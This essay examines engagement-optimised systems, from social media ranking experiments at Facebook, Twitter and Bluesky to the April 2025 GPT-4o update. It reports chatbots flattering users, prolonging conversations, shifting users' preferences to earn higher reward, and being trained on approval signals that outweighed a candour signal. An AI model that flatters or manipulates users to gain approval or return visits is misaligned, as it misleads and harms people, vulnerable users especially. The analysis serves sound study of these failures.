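Shirali finds that a mildly annoying way to object, such as an extra button to click, makes steering easier. In the first example, if a click lowers the user's utility by 1 and tempting items keep them engaged twice as long, they need to look only 3.5 interactions ahead instead of five. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming manner prolongs conversations and delays progress. The result is again theoretical, and Shirali assumes that users know how much each kind of item is worth to them.

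Users have even less influence in live experiments, because the company chooses one version for everybody. A person who forces themselves to stay away from a flattering chatbot removes only one returning user from a test arm of several thousand people.

### Preferences that change through use

Neither model allows a person's preferences to change as they use the product, but there is good evidence that these preferences do change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would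 choose a human.

| Topics | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The non-personal group barely changed, so the change seems to come from what people talked about and not just from a month of practice with ChatGPT. Among people who chose their own topics, though, the share choosing a human did not fall significantly more than in the non-personal group. The answers also describe only intentions, and Shi and colleagues didn't check whether anyone actually talked to friends less.

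Even a five-minute conversation can change whether people prefer to talk to an AI or a human. In two other experiments, the same researchers asked people which they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with, an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared regardless of which they had originally wanted.

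The results don't show whether these people's preferences got better or worse. The participants may simply have learned something. Those who talked to the AI came away thinking it gave more emotional support than they had expected, and a preference based on experience is in one sense better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning from changes that leave a preference no better informed, such as drift or adaptation to an addictive environment. The lonely user's contentment could have come from either.

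Training methods that rely on preferences mostly ignore such changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that these methods fit the AI to a fixed snapshot of preferences while the user keeps changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds a variable for the person's current preferences to the standard mathematical description of an AI's decisions. Each action by the AI can change both the state of the world and that variable. An AI can then earn a high score either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and the paper shows that existing training methods may reward the second.

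Suppose a user at first rates a week of frank conversation 6 out of 10 and a week of flattery 5, but after one week of flattery rates each further week of it 9. Over ten weeks, frankness totals 60 points and flattery totals 5 + 9 × 9 = 86, although ten weeks of flattery would be worth only 50 by the user's original standards. The frank version would score higher in a one-week experiment, and the flattering version would score higher in a ten-week one. Experiments are usually run for longer to catch effects that appear late, but here a longer experiment gives more weight to preferences that the product itself created.

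### Objections to reflective preferences

If behaviour and ratings can mislead in these ways, one alternative is to rely on reflective preferences. Philosophers turned to them because simpler desire theories failed in a series of cases described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The simplest theory equates welfare with the satisfaction of present desires, which implies that an angry teenager who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off doing so. Another theory adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy. Under this theory the drug improves the user's life because each day adds another satisfied desire, yet there is no reason to start taking it. Likewise, a chatbot that created the need it met would score well on return visits.

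Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole handles the case of the drug, but not that of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he can't imagine working as a cook or a gardener. He needs better information to make his choice. Even full information may not be enough. John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who is fully informed and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her. Others take the case to show that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want.

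People also need the right kind of information. Trying the alternatives would help the orphan, but in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants still picked a flattering chatbot after also talking to a neutral one and a challenging one.

The most immediate difficulty for a company is that reflective preferences are hard to observe, and people's answers depend heavily on the question. When Shi and colleagues asked people to choose between an AI and a human stranger, between 63% and 76% chose the AI. In the month-long study, the question didn't say that the human was a stranger, and only about 25% said at the outset that they would choose AI. The studies differed in other ways too, but participants in the month-long study may well have been thinking of a friend or a therapist. A company that wanted to show its users preferred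 its chatbot to people could probably find a question that produced this result.

Some critics doubt that people have reflective preferences to observe. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that basing welfare on what people would want if fully informed is unworkable. Others add that a fully informed version of a person might be so different that its wishes would have little bearing on the real person's good. The economist Robert Sugden denies that each of us has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences. His objection also applies to the reflective self that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe, which knows exactly how much it wants to consume.

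Fumagalli answers that most of these criticisms apply only to ideal preferences. A theory based on informed preferences doesn't have to assume an inner agent. It only has to identify which of a person's preferences rest on accurate information and are reasonably consistent with one another, both of which are matters of degree. One method, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts option A as better for a person than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the person's choice between them varies with features of the situation that don't affect their welfare, the method doesn't rank them, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

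This method would be quite useful for chatbots. If a user prefers a flattering reply because they believe a false statement in it, and would change their mind when shown the error, the company can disregard that choice. If a student understands both a hint and a solution but sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, the company has to accept that it doesn't know which is better for the student. That isn't enough to decide a launch, but it keeps the company from assuming that the option the student picks more often is the right one.

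The philosopher Daniel Hausman's more basic objection is that finding out what people would prefer if informed is not the same as finding out what is good for them. Fumagalli replies that the two coincide in most ordinary cases and that the disputed cases are hard for every theory of welfare. The reply is fair, but the lonely user is one of the disputed cases, and many people talk to chatbots for company.

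### Paternalism

A company that acts on its users' reflective preferences seems to be claiming that it knows users better than they know themselves. Fumagalli reports that Sugden and others make this complaint about economists who rely on informed preferences. A chatbot company is at least as open to it, because staff who disapprove of some use of a chatbot can always say that users would disapprove too if they thought about it, even when no user has said so. Staff have also misjudged users before, as the complaints about Fable 5 showed.

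One reply is that believing something would be good for someone doesn't give anyone the right to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism. A company could believe that the student would be better off with hints and give the solution anyway. It could also believe that running one's own life is part of living well. But a company can't avoid the problem by refusing to interfere, because its chatbot needs some default response. Choosing the default that brings the most users back isn't neutral, since it can favour people's impulses over their plans.

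A reflective preference belongs to the user, who can often express it directly. If a student switches on a hints-only mode in September, the company isn't being paternalistic when the chatbot withholds a solution in November. Someone with bipolar disorder could ask in advance for a chatbot that questions large purchases. These arrangements let people choose between their own conflicting preferences. But many users never open the settings, and the company still has to decide how the chatbot should treat them.

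Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose dropping preferences as the target and asking what a good assistant would do. In their description, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It puts the user's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, and lets those values change without manipulating them. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might try to dissuade them and might refuse to help.

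This would clearly rule out just agreeing with the person in a manic episode. It gives less guidance on the student, since good tutors and good secretaries would treat the same request differently. The paternalism objection also still applies, but now to whoever writes the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on it, but at present companies mostly write their own. Users can at least read and criticise a written standard, whereas a preference for one arm of an experiment over another comes without reasons.

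The objection is strongest when a competent adult risks only their own interests and there is little evidence that they would want anything different on reflection. The student and the lonely user both come close to fitting that description. A company should not cut off the lonely user's evening conversations, but if a new version makes that user come back more often, the company need not count that as a success.

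## What social media feeds learned from optimising for engagement

Social media companies tested feeds on live users long before anyone tested chatbots this way. A feed's ranking algorithm decides which posts a person sees first, and most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the person will click, comment, share or keep watching. The company also chooses how strongly to demote posts that are false, hostile or otherwise harmful. This choice closely resembles setting an AI model's level of caution, although a feed doesn't refuse requests. In 2020, Facebook based the choice partly on how often people came back.

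### The "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached a large audience. A team trained a model to predict these answers and used it to move posts that users would probably call bad further down people's feeds. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that in early tests people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote in an internal summary. Sessions were the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely.

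The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved the change.

In effect, Facebook used sessions as a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse by more than a set amount, regardless of the main metric. It reduced the harm only as far as it could without losing visits. Users had given it conflicting evidence. They said the posts were bad but visited more often when the posts stayed near the top of the feed.

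Roose and colleagues do not say how far sessions fell, so it is unclear how much use Facebook would have lost. A company spokesman told them that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The approved version may also have been better than no demotion at all. The survey was not a neutral measure of what users thought, either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

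### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook tried to fix its feed by choosing a better engagement metric. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interactions with friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company also had a commercial motive, because comments and original posts had been declining.

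In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz used internal documents to describe how Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Comments earned the same points whether people were consoling the author or quarrelling. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people knew each other.

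The change worked by the company's main metrics. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and daily use mostly improved. Feedback from users was less clear. Many told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal comparison in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being.

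The change also affected what people wrote. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. An ordinary live experiment would miss most of this effect. If Facebook had given the new algorithm to only 10% of users, parties would have kept writing for the other 90%. After a full launch, even a control group kept on the old algorithm would have seen the more negative posts.

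Facebook's staff traced part of the problem to a component that promoted posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening it for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to a colleague's memo he set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, its measure of "meaningful social interactions", to make the feed healthier, but under this condition a drop in MSI could block a change intended to do the same.

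Facebook included growth metrics even in its work on preventing violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, announces a month-long test of three ways to slow viral posts in countries at risk of unrest. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Measuring growth in such a test is reasonable, and the note doesn't say how much a fall in sessions would have counted against a method that reduced incitement.

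### Engagement and what people say they want

Outside researchers have since compared what an engagement-based feed shows people with what they say they want to see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order, without being told which was which. Because each person judged both feeds, differences between people couldn't explain the results.

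The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
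| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years viewed about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. From usage alone, Twitter would have concluded that people greatly preferred the algorithm's choices, but when asked, they barely preferred them overall and liked its political choices less. We would expect such a gap if people have an impulsive self and a reflective self, although they may also give survey answers that make them look good.

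Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they say they want could therefore strengthen echo chambers. This problem largely went away when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. They had so few tweets to choose from that a platform with thousands per person might do better, by finding civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

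*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why engagement and stated values diverge. The researchers surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts that each person followed. The correlation between a person's values and those in the posts was 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is perfect opposition. For the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts, it was −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm favoured the posts that matched them less.

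Replies probably explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but often replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if all the other actions were likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

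### Experiments with less hostile feeds

Removing hostile posts seemed to reduce visits to Facebook, but recent experiments suggest that the loss is often small. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 politically committed users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed. The diversified feed demoted very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely to.

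Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed consistently contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement-based feed didn't make people post, like or share significantly more. These results are encouraging, but people who enjoy a feed more won't necessarily return to it more often, and Bluesky's left-leaning users may not resemble Facebook's.

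*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds. Some rankings promoted posts showing compassion or reasoning, others replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes, and one added news from reliable sources. Together, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

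Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A company that judged the rankings by time spent would have rejected them on Facebook and launched them on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, so a company that judged the rankings by satisfaction would have counted this against them. But the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 without a significant drop in reported experience. Adding news reduced hostility by about as much but left people less happy with what they saw.

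Hiding toxic content can also be bad for the people it is meant to protect. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) studied 664 people over six weeks. For a randomly chosen majority, a browser extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. For the comparison group, it hid either nothing or random posts.

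Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people with the toxicity filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and mental health worsened more for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the filter removed both hostility and news of what people's friends and political allies were arguing about.

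This effect is surprisingly large; the researchers cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in their much larger sample, though they mostly reordered or replaced posts rather than hiding everything above a threshold. The filter result needs replication before anyone designs a policy around it. But if it is right, staff can't assume more caution is safer, and satisfaction surveys may not reveal the mistake, since people with the filter were no more likely than the others to report that their social media experience had changed.

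### Experiments that found no effect on polarisation

The largest experiments on Facebook and Instagram give less reason to worry about ranking. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, during the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Reducing how much people saw from politically like-minded sources for three months had no measurable effect on polarisation. Another experiment replaced the ranked feeds with chronological ones. People spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

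Turning ranking off also made some of the content worse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds had included quality signals that the chronological ones lacked, so a company that simply switched off its engagement algorithm would lose those protections.

These findings are good evidence that a few months of a different feed don't transform people's politics, but weaker evidence that ranking never mattered. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current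 events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused. Similarly, if a chatbot company moved people to a less flattering model after a year with a flattering one, it might find no change in their attitudes and wrongly conclude that the flattery had no effect.

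Small effects are also hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed is

people per arm ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. It gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold. For d = 0.05, each arm needs about 6,400 people who answer the survey. Large platforms and chatbot companies can afford that, but they have to ask the question and wait for the effect. Facebook often found its sentiment surveys too noisy to guide everyday decisions, while it could count sessions automatically.

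### Surveys, quality signals and longer experiments

Platforms haven't relied on engagement alone. In Lawfare, writers with long experience of working in and studying large platforms argue that companies care about more than engagement, because a company that wants its platform to last must also keep it healthy. Experiments that ran long enough provide some evidence for this.

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality signals, such as those that demote clickbait. After one month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it was higher than among users without the change. Platforms typically run launch experiments for one or two weeks, as Meta did for a week with its chatbot characters.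 A test that short would probably have led both Facebook and YouTube to the wrong decision, even if they cared only about keeping users.

Facebook's fall in sessions after the first "bad for the world" test might have reversed in the same way, but nobody knows because the team changed its approach after early tests. Even in the long run, though, what is good for the world may not be good for sessions. Unlike clickbait, which disappoints the person who clicks on it, a false story that confirms someone's beliefs may please them for years.

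Surveys can also enter the ranking directly. A platform asks a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the prediction to each post's score:

score = P(comment) + 0.2 × P(worth your time)

Suppose a provocative post has a 10% chance of getting a comment and a 30% chance that the user would call it worth their time, while a useful post has chances of 4% and 70%. Ranking by comments alone puts the provocative post first. Adding the survey term, with a weight of 0.2 invented for this example, gives the provocative post a score of 0.16 and the useful post 0.18, so the useful post ranks first. The company's choice of weight determines how much users' stated preferences count.

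Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper were using such surveys. In a 15-day test, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though there is no clear public evidence for this. The predictions are crude, and at one platform their correlation with people's actual answers was only about 0.2. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answers. For instance, asking whether a post makes someone angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry.

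Letting people set their own feeds means platforms don't have to guess what they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which participants chose how much weight to give different values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein warns in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that such a tool could produce feeds that merely echo a person's tastes. Few people use controls, however. When Instagram's parent company let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% chose to do so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Defaults probably matter just as much for how often a chatbot warns or disagrees.

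### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Chatbot companies run the same kind of experiment as social media companies, often for as short a time, and can count return visits far more easily than they can measure harm. Like Facebook, a chatbot company could find that a more cautious version works as intended but brings fewer people back, and then weaken the caution until visits recover. This could happen simply because the team revises a version when visits fall but not when harm rises modestly.

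Optimising a chatbot for engagement, however, is more likely to make it agreeable than angry. People reply to a stranger's post to argue with it, but few would keep returning to an assistant that provoked them.

A feed also has to choose among posts that other people have written. If every popular post about an election is hostile, the algorithm can only show them less often. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer can train it to give a safe answer that is also useful, as OpenAI did with safe completions. A chatbot also has no equivalent of the Polish party, which changed what it wrote to suit the algorithm. However, the company is more directly responsible for a chatbot's replies, because its own model wrote them.

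Most chatbot replies have only one reader, so the company usually has only that user's reaction to judge them by. If the user is in a manic episode, nobody else in the conversation can say that the reply was harmful. Facebook, by contrast, could ask many people about the same post, and several platforms treat approval from people who usually disagree with each other as a sign of quality. Outside checks are also harder for chatbots, because conversations are private and there is no obvious neutral version to compare against. Researchers could audit X without its help because they could compare its feed with a chronological one.

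Users also notice caution more easily in a chatbot than in a feed. They know immediately when a chatbot refuses their question, but they rarely know that a feed has demoted a post, and those with the toxicity filter didn't report a change in their experience. Making a chatbot more cautious may therefore reduce return visits more than making a feed more cautious, which would put more pressure on the company to relax the setting.

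The comparison between feeds and chatbots is weakest when people use a chatbot to get something done. A programmer who returns every day because the code works has benefited in a way that someone scrolling through an argument may not have, and the company can check whether the code runs. Return visits are therefore better evidence of value here than for a feed, but they are no better as evidence of safety, because a chatbot that helps someone secretly read their partner's messages has also done what the user asked. When a chatbot can send emails or spend money, a single mistake can do damage before the user has rated anything.

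## Two chatbot cases: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and Meta's character models

Optimising for engagement has also shaped chatbots, as OpenAI and Meta have described in some detail. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had won a live experiment, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Meta spent more than a year training the AI characters in its apps to be more engaging, and mostly succeeded.

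### The version that won OpenAI's test

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used the product. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

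GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They A/B tested these on some users, and a version known internally as HH performed best. Four unnamed employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed only that the test users seemed to like the new model, and it has never published how large the improvement was.

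Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One unnamed member said the team thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users too effusively. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI agrees in its post-mortem that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of their formal test results. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the launch, and the company had a more specific warning than the testers' sense that something was off.

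OpenAI also had a written standard that HH broke. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included instructions not to flatter users or agree with them all the time, as Fortune pointed out that week. But none of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Without a score for flattery, OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against good results from the offline tests and the live experiment, and it relied on the results.

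### Three days in April

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately began posting examples of its absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

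The public evidence doesn't show that the live experiment measured wrongly what users liked. OpenAI has not said that return visits or ratings fell during those days, and the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call its "most vocal users". HH might well have kept winning on the measures that got it released. An A/B test records only how users react in their own private conversations, where they can enjoy praise that would look ridiculous in somebody else's screenshot.

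OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG. The company described it as more balanced, and compared with HH it was. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI made a sycophantic model the default again while it worked on the problem.

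### A fault in training and a fault in the launch decision

OpenAI mistakenly used its users' approval twice, first to train the model and then to overrule the people who doubted the result.

When OpenAI trained the April update, it combined the new thumbs data with several other reward signals. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It hasn't published the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen:

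reward = (1 − t) × primary score + t × approval score

Suppose a candid reply has a primary score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering reply has scores of 0.6 and 0.9. If the approval score's weight, t, is 0.2, the candid reply has a combined score of 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours candour. Training favours flattery once t exceeds 1/3. At t = 0.4, for example, the combined scores are 0.68 for the candid reply and 0.72 for the flattering one.

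Suppose two changes to the training recipe each raise t from 0 to 0.2. A team that tested either change alone would still get a candid model, but with both, t would be 0.4 and the model would learn to flatter. OpenAI describes something similar. It usually tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own.

The thumbs data can't fully explain the sycophancy, because GG was already sycophantic and OpenAI added that signal only with HH. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a likely source of the earlier problem. This Wall Street Journal report relies heavily on unnamed people who worked on the models. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they picked. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on those choices, a method that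 staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. One person said the method raised daily use of ChatGPT by a "wow" amount, much more than a small but statistically significant gain. This success encouraged engineers to keep using the method, even though some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

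The launch decision was a different kind of mistake. A flattering candidate does no harm to the public unless the company releases it, and testers had warned OpenAI. The company relied instead on the live experiment, which was much weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained HH partly to win users' approval and then checked it by measuring users' approval, so HH would have scored well whether it had become more useful or just more flattering. Still, preferring the test results wasn't absurd, because the testers had only an impression to offer and staff elsewhere have misjudged what users want.

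The two faults also need different remedies. A company that removed thumbs data from training could still release a model that had become sycophantic for another reason, as GG had. With stricter launch checks alone, a company would keep producing candidates that failed them.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with praise that people soon tire of, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped HH, which also won on daily return, a longer-term measure than a rating of a single reply. Someone who grows used to flattery may also be satisfied with it for months.

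### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Users had the opposite complaint about OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. It agreed less readily and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer apps the same day, without notice. Some users said they had lost a friend. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes another who relied on the old model for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance" and found GPT-5 too different.

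Altman announced the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. By 12 August every paying user could select it. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Altman said in the article that the company had overlooked some people's attachment to particular models, though he put them at "a very small percentage" of users.

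Vocal users complained in April about a model that flattered them and in August about losing one that did. Public complaints can reveal a problem that a live experiment misses, but they come only from people who care enough to post, so they are no more reliable than an experiment as a guide to how agreeable a model should be.

OpenAI then adjusted GPT-5 as well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company's announcement, which promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This procedure was better than April's because OpenAI tested directly for sycophancy before giving users more of the warmth they asked for. It didn't publish the tests, so nobody outside the company could judge whether they would have caught another model like HH.

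### The Code Orange memo

OpenAI denies that it is trying to maximise use and calls its aim "healthy engagement". In August 2025 it wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well," and added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

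In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four unnamed employees with access to the company's Slack said he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared a different code orange that spring, over sycophancy.

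A goal of more daily users doesn't strictly contradict the stated aim, since a person can open ChatGPT every day, get quick help and leave. The employees' accounts also don't show that OpenAI planned to reach the target by making the model less cautious, and the company improved the model's replies to people in distress that same month. But the target gave staff a specific number to raise, and the company had already seen that training on users' approval could raise it. No one has reported a comparable target for "healthy" use.

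OpenAI also gave users more choice that month. Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. Users could choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. These choices respect users' autonomy, but a user who is losing touch with reality can also choose the friendly personality.

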